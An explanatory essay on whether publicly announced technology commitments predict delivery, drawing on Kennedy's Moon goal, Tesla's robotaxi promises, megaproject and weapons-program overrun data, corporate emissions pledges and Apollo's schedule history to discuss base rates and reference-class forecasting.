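# Do publicly announced technology programs and deadlines predict actual delivery?

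## What is an announced commitment, and when does it predict delivery?

On May 25, 1961, President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to commit the United States to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely by the end of the decade. Apollo 11 did so in July 1969, as NASA's *The Decision to Go to the Moon* recounts. In April 2019, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, promised more than a million robotaxis (driverless taxis) for the following year. None was in service by the end of 2020, according to AP News' *Would you hail a 'robotaxi'?* (2025), published when a test fleet appeared.

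Governments and companies often make announcements like these. Legislators approve funding, investors buy shares and rivals change their plans based on them, and forecasters have to estimate the probability of delivery by the announced date. The speaker's tone is little help in making that estimate. Musk said "for sure", while Kennedy told Congress that he could not guarantee the country would ever be first in space.

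### What counts as a commitment

An announced commitment is a public statement by a government or company that it will do or achieve something, with or without a date. Statements about what could happen don't count. Someone who says that fusion power could one day be cheap has made no commitment, because there is no commitment they could be accused of breaking. The word "promise" can mean either kind of statement. In everyday speech a promise creates an obligation, but scholars of science and technology also use the word for potential, as in "a promising technology". In *Promises, promises, promises*, Nerlich (2017) analyzes a Twitter exchange in which one participant treated the researcher David Keith's remarks on artificially cooling the planet as a promise, and Keith replied that he was not sure what promise he had made.

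Some cases are borderline. Musk's statement "Next year, for sure, we'll have over 1 million robo taxis on the road", quoted in Business Insider's *Elon Musk admits Tesla's plan for a million-strong robotaxi network may not happen this year after all*, counts as a commitment because he ran the company that would have to build them, though it could be read as a prediction. Kennedy's sentence was formally a recommendation ("I believe that this nation should commit itself"), and it became the country's commitment once Congress funded it.

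Commitments also differ in what they promise. An outcome target is a promise of a result, such as a man on the Moon or a halving of cancer deaths. An activity target is a promise to do something within the promiser's control, such as spending a sum or publishing a report. One document often contains both. In 2023, 15 AI companies gave the White House a set of voluntary commitments, which *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) groups under three duties. Implementing security practices is an activity target because it is within a company's control, while earning the public's trust is an outcome target because it also depends on the public. Activity targets are easier to meet, and easier to meet without having any effect, so a good record on them is weak evidence that the same promiser will meet its outcome targets.

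### Six results

"Kept" and "broken" are too coarse for most real cases. Six results cover them better:

| Result | When it applies |
|---|---|
| On time | The whole of the promised thing exists by the promised date. |
| Late | The date passed first. The whole thing arrived afterwards, or the promiser is still working and has little to show. |
| Partly delivered | A substantial share of the promised thing exists and the rest does not. |
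| Redefined | The promiser changed the content or the date before the original could fail. |
| Abandoned | The promiser gave up, openly or by falling silent. |
| Impossible to check | The wording is too vague to test, or the evidence is private. |

A commitment is not scored until its date arrives. If it has no date, it can never be late, which is one reason an announcer might leave the date out.

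Delivery has to be judged against the first public wording of a commitment, because later versions don't show what changed. Such a change can look small, as it did in the White House commitments. In July 2023 they covered generative models more powerful than the "current industry frontier". When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the most advanced one the signing company had produced.

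The last row of the table matters most for AI. In the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe that past predictions about AI were mostly informal, with vague targets, and that nobody tracked them systematically. They add that the most informative data on how much AI is speeding up AI research, such as internal productivity figures, belongs to AI companies.

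### Forecast, cause and signal

An announcement can be a forecast by people with inside knowledge, a cause of the thing announced, or a signal meant to impress others, and Kennedy's speech was all three.

Kennedy was passing on an inside forecast when he told Congress that his administration had examined "where we may succeed and where we may not". According to NASA, he wanted a program that the United States had a strong chance of completing before the Soviet Union, and he chose a lunar landing after consulting Vice President Lyndon Johnson, NASA administrator James Webb and other officials. A listener who knew nothing about rockets could therefore learn something from the choice of goal, because people with access to the engineers had reviewed the options and picked this one. But Sarma and colleagues warn that AI companies and the forecasters around them share social circles and incentives,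 and so can make the same mistakes. If five companies name the same year, their agreement may be little more informative than a single forecast.

Kennedy was also trying to bring the landing about. In the same passage he asked for $531 million for the coming fiscal year and an estimated seven to nine billion more over five years. Sociologists have studied for decades how promises help bring about what they promise. Brown and Michael (2003) argue in *A Sociology of Expectations* that new technologies depend on expectations for momentum, especially before they reach the market, when investors must keep paying for something of unproven use. Joly and Le Renard (2021) argue that promises also coordinate the expectations of many separate actors. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) lists investment, talent and legitimacy as things a promise can attract, and each of these makes delivery more likely.

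The best-known example is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip grows at a steady rate. The chip industry adopted it as the baseline for shared technology roadmaps. Gordon Moore, quoted by Sarma and colleagues, called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every firm knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up with the predicted rate. An announcement can help in this way when a project lacks money or coordination. If the project needs a scientific discovery, an announcement can bring in money for the search but cannot determine when the discovery will happen, a limit that matters for the cases in later chapters.

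The speech shows the wish to impress just as plainly. Kennedy spoke six weeks after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first human in space, and he told Congress that no space project of the period would be "more impressive to mankind". Companies have audiences too. According to Reuters' *Tesla's once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026), investors have valued Tesla on the expectation that robotaxis and humanoid robots will one day bring in most of its revenue. The company lost more than $140 billion in market value after a July 2026 earnings call on which executives sounded more guarded about the rollout. A company in that position gains from announcing an early date whether or not it expects to meet it.

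### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker can make or go back on without penalty. Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that such statements can sometimes be informative, using the example of a job applicant, Sally. An employer has a demanding job and an easy one, and does not know how able she is. If Sally would be bored or overwhelmed in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie about her ability, and the employer can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and nobody can easily monitor how well she does it, she will claim high ability whether she has it or not, so the employer learns nothing from her claim.

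Sally's words are the same in both versions and equally easy to say, but the versions differ in whether she would have said them even if they were false. Farrell and Rabin also describe a middle case, from a model by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, in which the speaker wants to exaggerate only a little. Rough statements then still carry information, but precise ones do not.

A company can have reason to be accurate with its suppliers and, at the same time, to exaggerate to its shareholders. If a carmaker tells its battery supplier to expect orders for a million cars and the number is wrong, it will pay for surplus batteries or idle factories. When it gives shareholders the same number, it may benefit from overstating it. A forecaster who can find out what a company has told its suppliers should usually rely on that over its public announcements.

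Farrell and Rabin offer two tests for statements about plans. A message is "self-signaling" if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is "self-committing" if, once the listener believes it, the speaker does best by carrying it out. The chip roadmap does well on the second test, since a firm that expects its rivals to keep to the roadmap has a strong reason to do the same. Promises between two competitors to hold back usually fail both tests, because each wants the other to believe the promise whether or not it is true, and each gains by breaking it. Farrell and Rabin concede that real people lie somewhat less than the theory predicts.

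A costly signal is a statement or act that would be expensive for someone who did not mean it. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, distinguishes four kinds. Speakers can tie their hands by making a promise in front of an audience that will punish them for backing down. They can sink costs at the outset, for instance by building a testing facility. They can accept installment costs, which come later, such as continuing inspections. They can also take on reducible costs, which they pay up front and may recover depending on what they do next.

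An expensive announcement helps distinguish a sincere company from an insincere one only if the expense is large enough and falls more heavily on the insincere company. A lavish launch event costs both the same, so it does not help. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States could reassure rivals about powerful AI, points out that a public promise binds only if the speaker would lose more than they gain by breaking it, and that the potential gain may grow enormously after the promise is made. It also points out that the people in charge change, and so do the aims of those who stay. Either change can lead to a promise being broken, even if it was honest when made.

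Even a strong costly signal is much better evidence of intent than of ability. Investors who put a billion dollars into a fusion company have shown that they are serious, but not that the machine will work. For outcome targets, whether the technology will work is often the harder question.

### How far a promise should move a forecast

Bayes' rule puts all this into one multiplication. It is simplest in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so that a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) sets out, evidence changes the odds by a factor called the likelihood ratio:

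odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

For a promise, the likelihood ratio is how much more probable the announcement is if delivery will follow than if it will not. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, has a medical example whose numbers carry over well. Suppose that one project in five of some kind succeeds, that 90% of the future successes announce a date, and that 30% of the future failures do so too. Then:

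1/4 × 0.9/0.3 = 3/4, which is a probability of 3/7, or about 43%.

Counting gives the same answer. Of 100 such projects, 18 of the 20 that succeed and 24 of the 80 that fail make announcements, so 18 of the 42 announced projects succeed. Most of these promises fail, but each is still evidence of success because it raises the chance from 20% to 43%. The encyclopedia gives a starker example from American death rates for 2000. Learning that a randomly chosen person was 75 or older raised the chance that they died that year from 0.9% to 8.2%, though more than nine in ten people of that age survived the year.

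The opposite case is a promise that is reliable but doesn't help a forecaster. A minister might promise that more homes will have fast internet in five years, in a country where the number has risen every year. The chance of a rise is 95% whatever the minister does, which is odds of 19 to 1. Any minister would make the promise whether or not a rise was coming, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 19 to 1.

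Whether an announcement should change a listener's estimate is a separate question from whether it changed the outcome. An astronomer who publishes the date of an eclipse has no effect on the eclipse but informs anyone who has not done the calculation. The minister's announcement neither informs listeners nor affects the outcome. Someone deciding how much credit a program deserves needs to know whether the announcement changed the outcome, while someone deciding what to expect needs to know only whether it should change their estimate.

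The starting odds come from a base rate, which is how often commitments of a given kind have been delivered in the past. A forecaster calculates it from a reference class, the set of past cases judged similar enough to use. If every case in that class was an announced program, the base rate already includes the effect of announcing. In the example above, it would be 43%, and multiplying the odds by three again would wrongly raise the estimate to about 70%. Only further facts, such as a voted budget or a penalty for failure, should change the estimate from 43%.

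### The promises people remember

Base rates are hard to estimate from memory because of survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that lasted long enough to be noticed. People who cite Kennedy's Moon speech as proof that a bold public deadline works are citing only one of its proposals. The speech ran for 46 minutes, according to NASA's *60 Years Ago*, and the Moon came near the end. Before that, Kennedy proposed job training, a reorganization of the military and fallout shelters across the country, according to Astronomy's *May 25, 1961* (2026). Right after the Moon, he asked for $23 million to speed up work on Rover, a nuclear rocket that he said might one day reach "the very end of the solar system itself" but that never flew.

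The distortion can be large. If governments keep 20 of 100 bold promises, and people remember all 20 successes but only a quarter of the 80 failures, they remember 20 of each. The success rate then seems to be 50% when it is actually 20%.

Memory can err the other way too, because people remember vivid cases, and a famous failure is as vivid as a famous success. Musk's robotaxi dates are easy to recall because he kept renewing them, while hardly anyone remembers an agency that published a report in the month it had promised. A study can avoid both errors by collecting every commitment in a speech, strategy or company plan as first published, and then finding out what happened to each.

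## How often are announced projects and company pledges delivered?

Nobody has tracked every announced commitment to its end, but researchers and auditors have tracked particular kinds, sometimes in large samples. The share counted as kept ranges from one in two hundred to more than nine in ten across studies. Much of that spread comes from what each study counted as success and which cases it left out.

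### Large projects

Bent Flyvbjerg, an economic geographer, has assembled the largest sample. According to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, it holds more than 16,000 projects from over 20 fields and 136 countries, going back to 1910, and includes Olympic Games and nuclear power plants. Flyvbjerg and Gardner, who wrote *How Big Things Get Done*, compare each project's cost, completion date and benefits with what its planners had promised. Nearly 48% finished on budget, 8.5% finished on budget and on time, and 0.5% did both and also delivered the expected benefits.

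The 0.5% figure is a strict measure because it counts only projects that met their cost, schedule and benefit targets. A railway that opens slightly late, with slightly fewer passengers than forecast, fails along with a disastrous project. Forecasters usually care only about the date, and these figures don't include the share of projects that were on time regardless of cost. They do imply that fewer than one in five projects that kept to budget (85 out of 480) also kept to schedule.

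In other ways, the database may make project performance look better than it is. An abandoned project has no final cost to compare with its budget, so a sample like this one leans toward projects that finished. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes finding good projects with valid data as the hardest part of its forecasting method, which relies on such data. If well-run projects keep better records, the sample will have too many of them.

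A smaller sample, covering only transport projects, gave a much worse result. In *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), nine out of ten projects went over budget, and rail projects cost 44.7% more than planned on average. In an essay for the Cato Institute, Flyvbjerg took one in ten as a rough success rate for megaprojects on cost, on schedule and on benefits, and multiplied the three to get one success in a thousand. This treats the three as unrelated, although a project that stays on schedule is surely more likely to stay on budget. Widening the sample to more than 20 kinds of project made a bigger difference, raising the share on budget from about 10% to nearly 48%.

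### NASA

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviews NASA's major projects every year. GAO's *NASA* (2026), published in July, includes 18 projects in development, the phase in which NASA builds and tests hardware. Only two of them reported new delays over the past year, totaling two months. Thirteen of the 18 had no delay against their original schedules.

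But only one of those thirteen, the space probe IMAP, had launched. NASA had cancelled another and paused or stopped work on three more. The other eight have dates in late 2027 or after, so they have not yet had the chance to be late. The four projects that finished development during the review are a better test:

| Project | Original date | Reset date | Actual date | Against original | Against reset |
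|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMAP, a space probe | December 2025 | none | September 2025 | 3 months early | – |
| NISAR, a US–Indian radar satellite | September 2022 | October 2024 | July 2025 | 34 months late | 9 months late |
| LBFD, a quiet supersonic aircraft | January 2022 | October 2024 | October 2025 | 45 months late | 12 months late |
| Orion, a crew capsule | April 2023 | May 2024 | April 2026 | 36 months late | 23 months late |

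NASA sets a new baseline when a project's estimated development cost exceeds its existing baseline by 30% or more, or when a senior official decides that other events justify it. Orion was three years late by its original date but only 23 months late by its current baseline. All three projects with reset dates also missed their new dates, even though NASA set them when the projects were years further along.

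GAO's "original" dates come later than NASA's earliest ones, because NASA commits to a schedule only at the end of an early phase called formulation, after the project team has finished developing the technology and completed a preliminary design. Seventeen more projects were still in formulation and had no official date, and any that NASA cancels at that stage will never count as late. The figures therefore cover only promises that engineers made when they already knew a good deal about the project. A date that a politician announces at the start of a program is probably less likely to be met.

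NASA does much better at eventually delivering its projects. GAO lists 52 major projects that ended development between its 2009 and 2026 reports, and 47 of them (90%) launched, flew or reached working order. NASA cancelled three, and the other two launched but failed to reach orbit. Its record on costs falls somewhere in between. In GAO's *NASA* (2025), 30 of 53 projects had kept their development costs within 15% of the baseline, while three projects in Artemis, the current Moon program, accounted for almost half of all overruns.

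### Weapons programs

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 75 major Department of Defense weapon programs. Of these, 43 had reached initial operational capability, the point at which some units have the weapon in its minimum usable form. They took 132 months on average from the start of the program. Another 17 had not reached it and were expected to take 149 months. The remaining 15 either had no date for reaching it or had a classified one.

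Those figures are durations, and a program can take 12 years and still be on time. GAO looked closely at delays in 32 programs. Only two had officially moved their delivery date by more than a year since the last review. Eight others had postponed the tests and production decisions that must come before delivery but kept their delivery dates, which GAO doubts they will meet. Six programs had gone more than a year without a delivery date while they worked out a new one. Counting only official postponements would therefore miss most of the programs with schedule problems.

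*Delusions of Success*, a 2022 conference paper by Voth, Moseley and Hawpe, compares the planned and actual time to initial capability for 116 programs that started between 1962 and 2012, including ships, missiles, vehicles and aircraft. Roughly three in four were late, and the average overrun was 37.6%.

Based on the means that Voth and colleagues give for each type of weapon, the 116 programs were planned to take about 69 months on average but took about 85, which is 23% longer. This is lower than 37.6% because that figure averages each program's own percentage overrun, and programs with short schedules tended to overrun by larger percentages. Someone forecasting a ten-year program should probably expect an overrun closer to 23%.

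Schedules did not improve over the 50 years. The sample also leaves out programs that never delivered, because Voth and colleagues could use only those with both an estimated and an actual date. GAO's review includes examples of the kind of program left out. The Army ended its M-10 Booker armored vehicle program after more than seven years of development. The Navy cut its Constellation frigate program from 20 ships to two. The Air Force's acquisition chief recommended cancelling a control system for GPS satellites after 13 years and more than $7 billion.

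### The planning fallacy

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman that may help explain why the errors run so consistently in one direction. Kahneman once joined a team of academics and teachers writing a new school curriculum in Israel. Each member wrote down an estimate of how long the job would take, and these ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's expert on curriculum development how similar teams had fared. He said that about 40% had given up, and he could not think of any others that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He judged the present team slightly below average. They carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

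The expert knew all of this when he wrote down his estimate. Kahneman and his collaborators call the error the planning fallacy. People underestimate the time, cost and risk of what they plan to do, and overestimate its benefits, because they base their forecasts on the details of the plan. Kahneman calls this the inside view. Taking the outside view means setting those details aside and looking at how similar efforts turned out.

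A simple prompt can move people some way toward the outside view. In one study, students entering college expected on average to do better than 84% of their peers. Another group first answered questions about their own and their peers' entrance scores, and their average rating was 20% lower, though still too high.

Planners may also be lying about costs. Flyvbjerg distinguishes optimism, a kind of self-deception, from strategic misrepresentation, in which planners knowingly understate costs to win funding over other projects. He expects misrepresentation to explain more, and optimism less, where political pressure is stronger. He rejects poor data and crude models as the explanation because honest errors should scatter around zero and shrink as methods improve. Errors in transport cost forecasts were not centered on zero, and they had not shrunk in 70 years.

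I don't think those grounds rule out every innocent explanation, because selection can also produce one-sided errors. Suppose ten agencies each make an honest estimate, some a little too high and some a little too low. A ministry that funds the cheapest project will tend to pick one whose estimate was too low. For correcting a date, it matters little which explanation is right, because optimism, lying and selection all bias estimates in the same direction, and past overruns already include the effects of all three.

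### Turning past overruns into a corrected date

Reference-class forecasting is a procedure for taking the outside view. The forecaster picks a class of similar past projects, works out how their results were distributed, and places the new project in that distribution. The British government adopted the method for large transport projects in 2004, after the Treasury found that officials appraising projects were systematically too optimistic.

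Voth and colleagues demonstrate it on the SM-6, a US Navy missile. The program started in June 2004 and planned to reach initial capability in 76 months, by September 2010. At that point, 18 earlier missile programs had reached the same milestone. Their schedule overruns, in percent and in order of size, were:

−15, 0, 0, 4, 8, 8, 14, 19, 22, 26, 29, 32, 44, 45, 65, 98, 98, 173

Only three of the 18 programs finished on time or early, so on this record the SM-6 had about a 17% chance of meeting its date. The median overrun was 24%. Adding that to the planned 76 months gives 94 months, which the program had an even chance of meeting. A safer estimate is about 125 months, which allows for a 65% overrun, since 15 of the 18 programs overran by that much or less.

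| Target | Overrun added | Duration | Rough date | Past programs that would have met it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official plan | none | 76 months | September 2010 | 3 of 18 |
| Even chance | 24% | 94 months | Spring 2012 | 9 of 18 |
| Safer date | 65% | 125 months | Autumn 2014 | 15 of 18 |

Voth and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the same overruns and got nearly the same estimates, 95 months at the 50% level and 124 at the 80% level. The missile reached initial capability in November 2013, after 115 months by their count. That was 39 months later than planned and about 20 months later than the 50% estimate, but within the 80% estimate.

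This missile had a larger overrun than 14 of the 18 programs before it, although a planner taking the inside view in 2004 would have had a good argument that it was easier than most. It combined the motor, airframe and warhead of one existing missile with the radar seeker of another.

One missile cannot show that the method works in general, and even the corrected dates were probably too early because the list includes only programs that had finished by June 2004. A program that started in 1998 with a four-year plan and overran by 170% would not have finished until about 2008, so it could not have been on the list. The five listed programs that started in the 1990s overran by 15% on average, and the 13 older ones by 46%. The missing slow finishers are a likelier explanation for this difference than real improvement, since Voth and colleagues found no improvement across all 116 programs. The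 same problem affects any young field, where only the quick projects have finished.

### Products

Companies that announce products early have similar trouble with dates. Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001), in *Truth or Consequences*, studied 123 software products that companies had announced before releasing them between 1985 and 1995, and 47% were more than three months late. The share that missed the announced date by any margin was probably higher. The industry calls software that exists mainly as an announcement "vaporware". Bayus, Jain and Rao argue that some of it was deliberate because companies announced early to discourage competitors from entering the market.

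Hendricks and Singhal (1997) looked at 101 firms that missed deadlines for introducing products and found that news of the delay cut their market value by 5.25% on average. This loss gives listed companies some reason to be careful with dates for specific products.

On the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, small creators who are new to the work raise money from backers for products that do not exist yet. *The Dynamics of Crowdfunding* (Mollick, 2014) followed 381 funded design and technology projects that had promised their backers a product. Over 75% were late, but only 14 had failed outright, meaning they had refunded the money or stopped answering backers. Projects that raised more money tended to be later. Some late projects had still not delivered when Mollick counted, so the final number of failures may have been higher.

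### Voluntary pledges

Voluntary pledges to behave better are the closest of these samples to AI companies' safety commitments because, unlike construction projects and products, they often have no customers waiting for them.

Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, used disclosures to CDP, the largest collection of company climate data, to follow 1,041 companies that had promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. They included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of the emissions from a company's own operations or from the energy it bought. Of these companies, 633 (61%) reported meeting the target, 88 (8.5%) missed it, and 320 (31%) never disclosed the result.

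Finnair was one of the companies whose climate goals disappeared. *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (Columbia News Service, 2025) reports that when 2020 came, the airline's target for that year was missing from its financial statements. Two new targets had replaced it, to roughly halve emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

The success rate depends heavily on how one counts the 320 companies whose targets vanished. If they are excluded, 633 of 721 companies met their targets, or 88%. If they all count as failures, the rate is 61%. Jiang and colleagues used the companies' own emissions data to calculate results for the vanished targets that called for a fixed cut in total emissions, and found that 63% would have missed. If that share holds for all 320, about 118 of them met their targets without saying so, and the overall rate is about 72%.

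Most companies that dropped a target would have missed it, but many would not. Jiang and colleagues suspect that some companies quietly dropped targets they would probably have missed, while others had moved to more ambitious ones. The pandemic explains little, as only 15% of the targets disappeared in 2020. Energy companies had only two open failures but the highest share of disappearances, at about 39%.

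Companies suffered little for missing their targets or for staying silent about it. Jiang and colleagues found 78 sustainability reports from companies that missed their targets, and only 26 disclosed the miss. The press reported on just three of the 88 companies' failures. The study found no significant effect of failure on share prices, environmental ratings or the tone of news coverage, although announcing the targets had improved both coverage and ratings. Share prices did fall after news articles about the misses at FedEx and Kraft Heinz, both of which had disclosed the failure in their own reports.

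All 1,041 companies had made pledges, so the 61% can't show whether pledging changed anything, because emissions might have fallen anyway. Measuring the effect of pledging requires a comparison with companies that made no pledge. King and Lenox (2000) made such a comparison in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. They studied Responsible Care, a program in which members of the US chemical industry's trade association promised to improve their safety and environmental performance. Using toxic emissions that plants reported to the government, they found that members improved more slowly than chemical companies outside the program.

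Companies choose whether to join, which complicates comparisons between members and nonmembers. Companies that polluted heavily for their size were more likely to be members, and whatever made them pollute more may also have slowed their improvement. Even so, King and Lenox found no sign that membership sped up improvement. They point to the lack of explicit penalties for members that did not meet the program's standards.

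### Why there is no single base rate

Much of the disagreement between these samples comes from measuring different outcomes. A NASA project in development has about a nine in ten chance of eventually flying, but a far lower chance of flying by its first official date. A forecaster has to decide which outcome to predict before looking up the odds.

After settling the question, a forecaster still has to choose a reference class, which *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* calls a matter of "both art and science". In 2004, someone forecasting the SM-6 could have argued that missile programs from the 1970s were irrelevant and used only the five from the 1990s. Their average overrun was 15%, which gives a forecast of 87 months. The average overrun across all 18 programs was 37%, which gives 104 months, and the median gives 94. All three forecasts are defensible, but the longest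 exceeds the shortest by almost a year and a half.

Flyvbjerg advises choosing a reference class broad enough to be statistically meaningful but narrow enough to be truly comparable, and those two aims conflict. Voth and colleagues lean toward breadth and kept every program they had dates for, arguing that discarding old or seemingly irrelevant ones lets the forecaster's own bias back in. I find that persuasive as a default. It also helps to choose the class before working out what it implies, and to check how much the answer changes across two or three classes.

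Errors in these samples mostly make delivery look better than it is. The schedule data exclude cancelled weapons, NASA starts measuring its schedules late, and pledges that disappear are easy to leave out of the count. Forecasters should therefore lower these rates, particularly for an early public announcement. The rates already include the effect of announcing, since nearly every case was a stated plan or promise.

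Past delivery rates are hardest to apply to new technology. Flyvbjerg concedes that the right reference class is harder to find when precedents are scarce, and that the outside view, which forecasts from the results of similar past projects, can miss unprecedented results. He argues that most large projects use familiar technology and are new only to the people doing them. A first Moon landing, commercial fusion plant or driverless taxi service is new to everyone, so the rates in this chapter are only a starting point for forecasting it.

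## Why did Apollo meet its deadline when later Moon programs did not?

Apollo 11 landed on July 20, 1969, a little over five months before Kennedy's deadline. Since then three presidents have committed NASA to sending astronauts back to the Moon, but as of December 2026 nobody has landed there since the last Apollo crew left in December 1972. NASA was responsible for all four, so comparing them is fairer than comparing promises by unrelated organizations. The four promises differed mainly in how the White House set the goal and in how much money and time NASA got.

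### Looking for a race to win

Eight days after Gagarin's flight, Kennedy (1961), in *Memorandum for Vice President*, asked Lyndon Johnson whether the United States could win a space contest with a laboratory in orbit, a trip around the Moon, an unmanned landing, or a crewed landing with a safe return. He also asked whether any other program promised "dramatic results in which we could win".

Wernher von Braun, who ran the NASA center that built large rockets, gave the most useful answer. In *Wernher von Braun to the Vice President of the United States* (1961), he rated the country's chances of being first at each option. He thought it did not have a good chance of being first with an orbiting laboratory. It had a "sporting chance" of sending a crew around the Moon first, in 1965 or 1966, and "an excellent chance" of landing a crew first, perhaps in 1967 or 1968 with an all-out crash program.

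The hardest option had the best odds because it needed a rocket about ten times as powerful as the best Soviet one. Neither country had such a rocket, so the Soviet lead mattered little. Other advisers gave similar dates. Dryden, in *Discussion Notes by the Deputy Administrator*, gave 1967 as a possible date for the earliest attempt, while NASA's existing plan had put the landing between 1970 and 1975. Johnson (1961), in *Evaluation of Space Program*, told Kennedy that the United States "could conceivably be first" by 1966 or 1967.

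Von Braun had an interest in the answer, since his center would build the rocket. But engineers had reached a similar view before Gagarin flew. The historian John Logsdon writes in *Project Apollo* that a NASA working group under George Low reported on February 7, 1961, that "no invention or breakthrough is believed to be required" for a safe landing, which it thought possible between 1968 and 1971. Low was not neutral either. In 1959 he had urged NASA to make a lunar landing its long-range goal, partly because it would be "easier to sell". Still, his group had settled on its dates before any president had asked for a race.

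### Room for error

Kennedy nearly promised an earlier date. Robert Seamans, then NASA's general manager, recalls in *Project Apollo* (2005) that a draft of the May 1961 speech called for a landing in 1967. James Webb, the head of NASA, telephoned Kennedy's speechwriter, Ted Sorensen, and objected to such a bold deadline. They compromised on "within the decade".

NASA kept planning for a landing in late 1967. When Kennedy asked in 1962 about going faster, Webb replied that a late 1967 landing already assumed "a vigorous and driving effort" and that late 1966 would take a high-risk crash program. The public deadline was therefore two years later than the engineers' target.

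Without those two extra years, Apollo would have missed its deadline by more than a year and a half. The draft deadline, the end of 1967, was 79 months after Kennedy's speech. The landing took 98 months, 24% longer than the draft allowed. Coincidentally, 24% was also the median overrun of the 18 missile programs in the previous chapter.

The same missile record gives a rough estimate of how much the slack improved Apollo's chances. By that record, Apollo had about a 17% chance of meeting the 1967 date. The public deadline allowed a 30% overrun, and 11 of the 18 missile programs (61%) stayed within that. Both figures are probably too high for Apollo, because building a missile is a far more familiar job than landing on the Moon, but the difference between them is more reliable.

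Webb added a margin to the cost estimate as well. Low's group had estimated $7 billion, but Seamans says that left out the Gemini missions, which rehearsed techniques for Apollo, and allowed too little for facilities and operations. According to Piers Bizony's book *The Man Who Ran the Moon*, as summarized in *Costs of Apollo and the Shuttle Program*, Webb's staff first brought him a projection of $10 billion. He complained that they were assuming everything would work every time, and they came back with $13 billion. He told Congress the program would cost upwards of $20 billion, explaining later that he had "put an administrator's discount on it".

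That story is second-hand, but *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* also puts NASA's initial estimates at about $20 billion. Apollo ended up costing $25.8 billion, according to data that Casey Dreier compiled for the Planetary Society, a space advocacy group. That is 29% more than the $20 billion figure and nearly twice the $13 billion one. Webb's padding covered only part of the overrun, but because of it he had to ask Congress for much less extra money than he would have with his staff's estimate.

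### The money arrived early

Congress added $549 million to NASA's budget soon after the speech, with little opposition. Together with an increase that Kennedy had approved in March, this raised the agency's budget by 89% in a single year. It rose by another 101% the next year and 38% the year after that. Federal budget records show what NASA spent:

| Fiscal year | NASA spending | Share of federal spending |
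|---|---|---|
| 1961 | $0.7 billion | 0.8% |
| 1962 | $1.3 billion | 1.2% |
| 1963 | $2.6 billion | 2.3% |
| 1964 | $4.2 billion | 3.5% |
| 1965 | $5.1 billion | 4.3% |
| 1966 | $5.9 billion | 4.4% |
| 1967 | $5.4 billion | 3.4% |
| 1968 | $4.7 billion | 2.7% |
| 1969 | $4.3 billion | 2.3% |

Congress approved its largest sum, $5.25 billion, for 1965, and spending peaked a year later because contractors take time to use the money. The shares depend on the measure. *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*, for example, gives 5.3% for 1965.

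Apollo survived three years of falling spending before the landing because NASA had already paid for much of the groundwork. The agency spent more than $2.2 billion on new facilities over the decade, 90% of it before 1966, and the number of contractor employees rose from 36,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965. By the time support in Congress weakened, cancelling the program would have meant abandoning existing launch pads, factories and rockets.

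### One test instead of several

Apollo fell behind schedule despite its funding. When George Mueller took over human spaceflight at NASA in September 1963, he asked two experienced engineers from outside Apollo for a private assessment. They reported that the landing "cannot likely be attained within the decade with acceptable risk" and that the first attempt would probably come in late 1971. By their estimate, the program had slipped four years from its 1967 plan in a little over two years. Logsdon notes that, by some accounts, Seamans asked for the briefing material to be destroyed.

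Mueller responded by changing how NASA tested rockets. Von Braun's team proved a rocket's lower stage in flight before adding working upper stages, and each step needed its own rocket and launch. Mueller ordered what became known as all-up testing, in which the first flight of the Saturn V, the Moon rocket, would carry three working stages and a complete spacecraft. A failure would be harder to diagnose and would destroy more hardware, but a success would make several separate test launches unnecessary.

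According to NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight*, all-up testing let Mueller cut the planned Saturn V flights without a crew from six to three, and NASA flew only two. He also cancelled all the crewed flights on the smaller Saturn I. Logsdon writes that engineers at von Braun's center were "incredulous" but could not offer a compelling counterargument. Von Braun later agreed that without all-up testing the landing could not have happened as early as 1969.

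NASA took a real risk with the Saturn V. The first one met all its test objectives in November 1967, but the second, in April 1968, had a separate failure in each of its three stages. Von Braun's team found the causes, and NASA put a crew on the third.

### What the fire cost

On January 27, 1967, a fire in an Apollo spacecraft killed Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee during a countdown rehearsal at Cape Canaveral. The review board found that the test conditions were "extremely hazardous" and that the spacecraft had faults in design, workmanship and quality control. According to NASA's history, the accident delayed the overall schedule by more than a year.

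The fire may not have delayed the landing by that much. By the end of 1966, before the fire, Apollo's managers in Washington were already saying publicly that a landing attempt would be difficult before the second half of 1969. Webb reprimanded von Braun that December for suggesting in an interview that a 1968 landing was possible. The landing came in July 1969, at the early end of what the managers had forecast before the fire.

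The lunar module, the craft that carried two astronauts down to the surface, would have delayed Apollo even if NASA had not had to redesign the burned spacecraft at the same time. Its builder, Grumman, was behind schedule and struggling with excess weight, and no module capable of landing was ready until summer 1969. According to the NASA history, more money probably would not have helped, because the module's designers had to solve basic technical problems that extra staff could not speed up.

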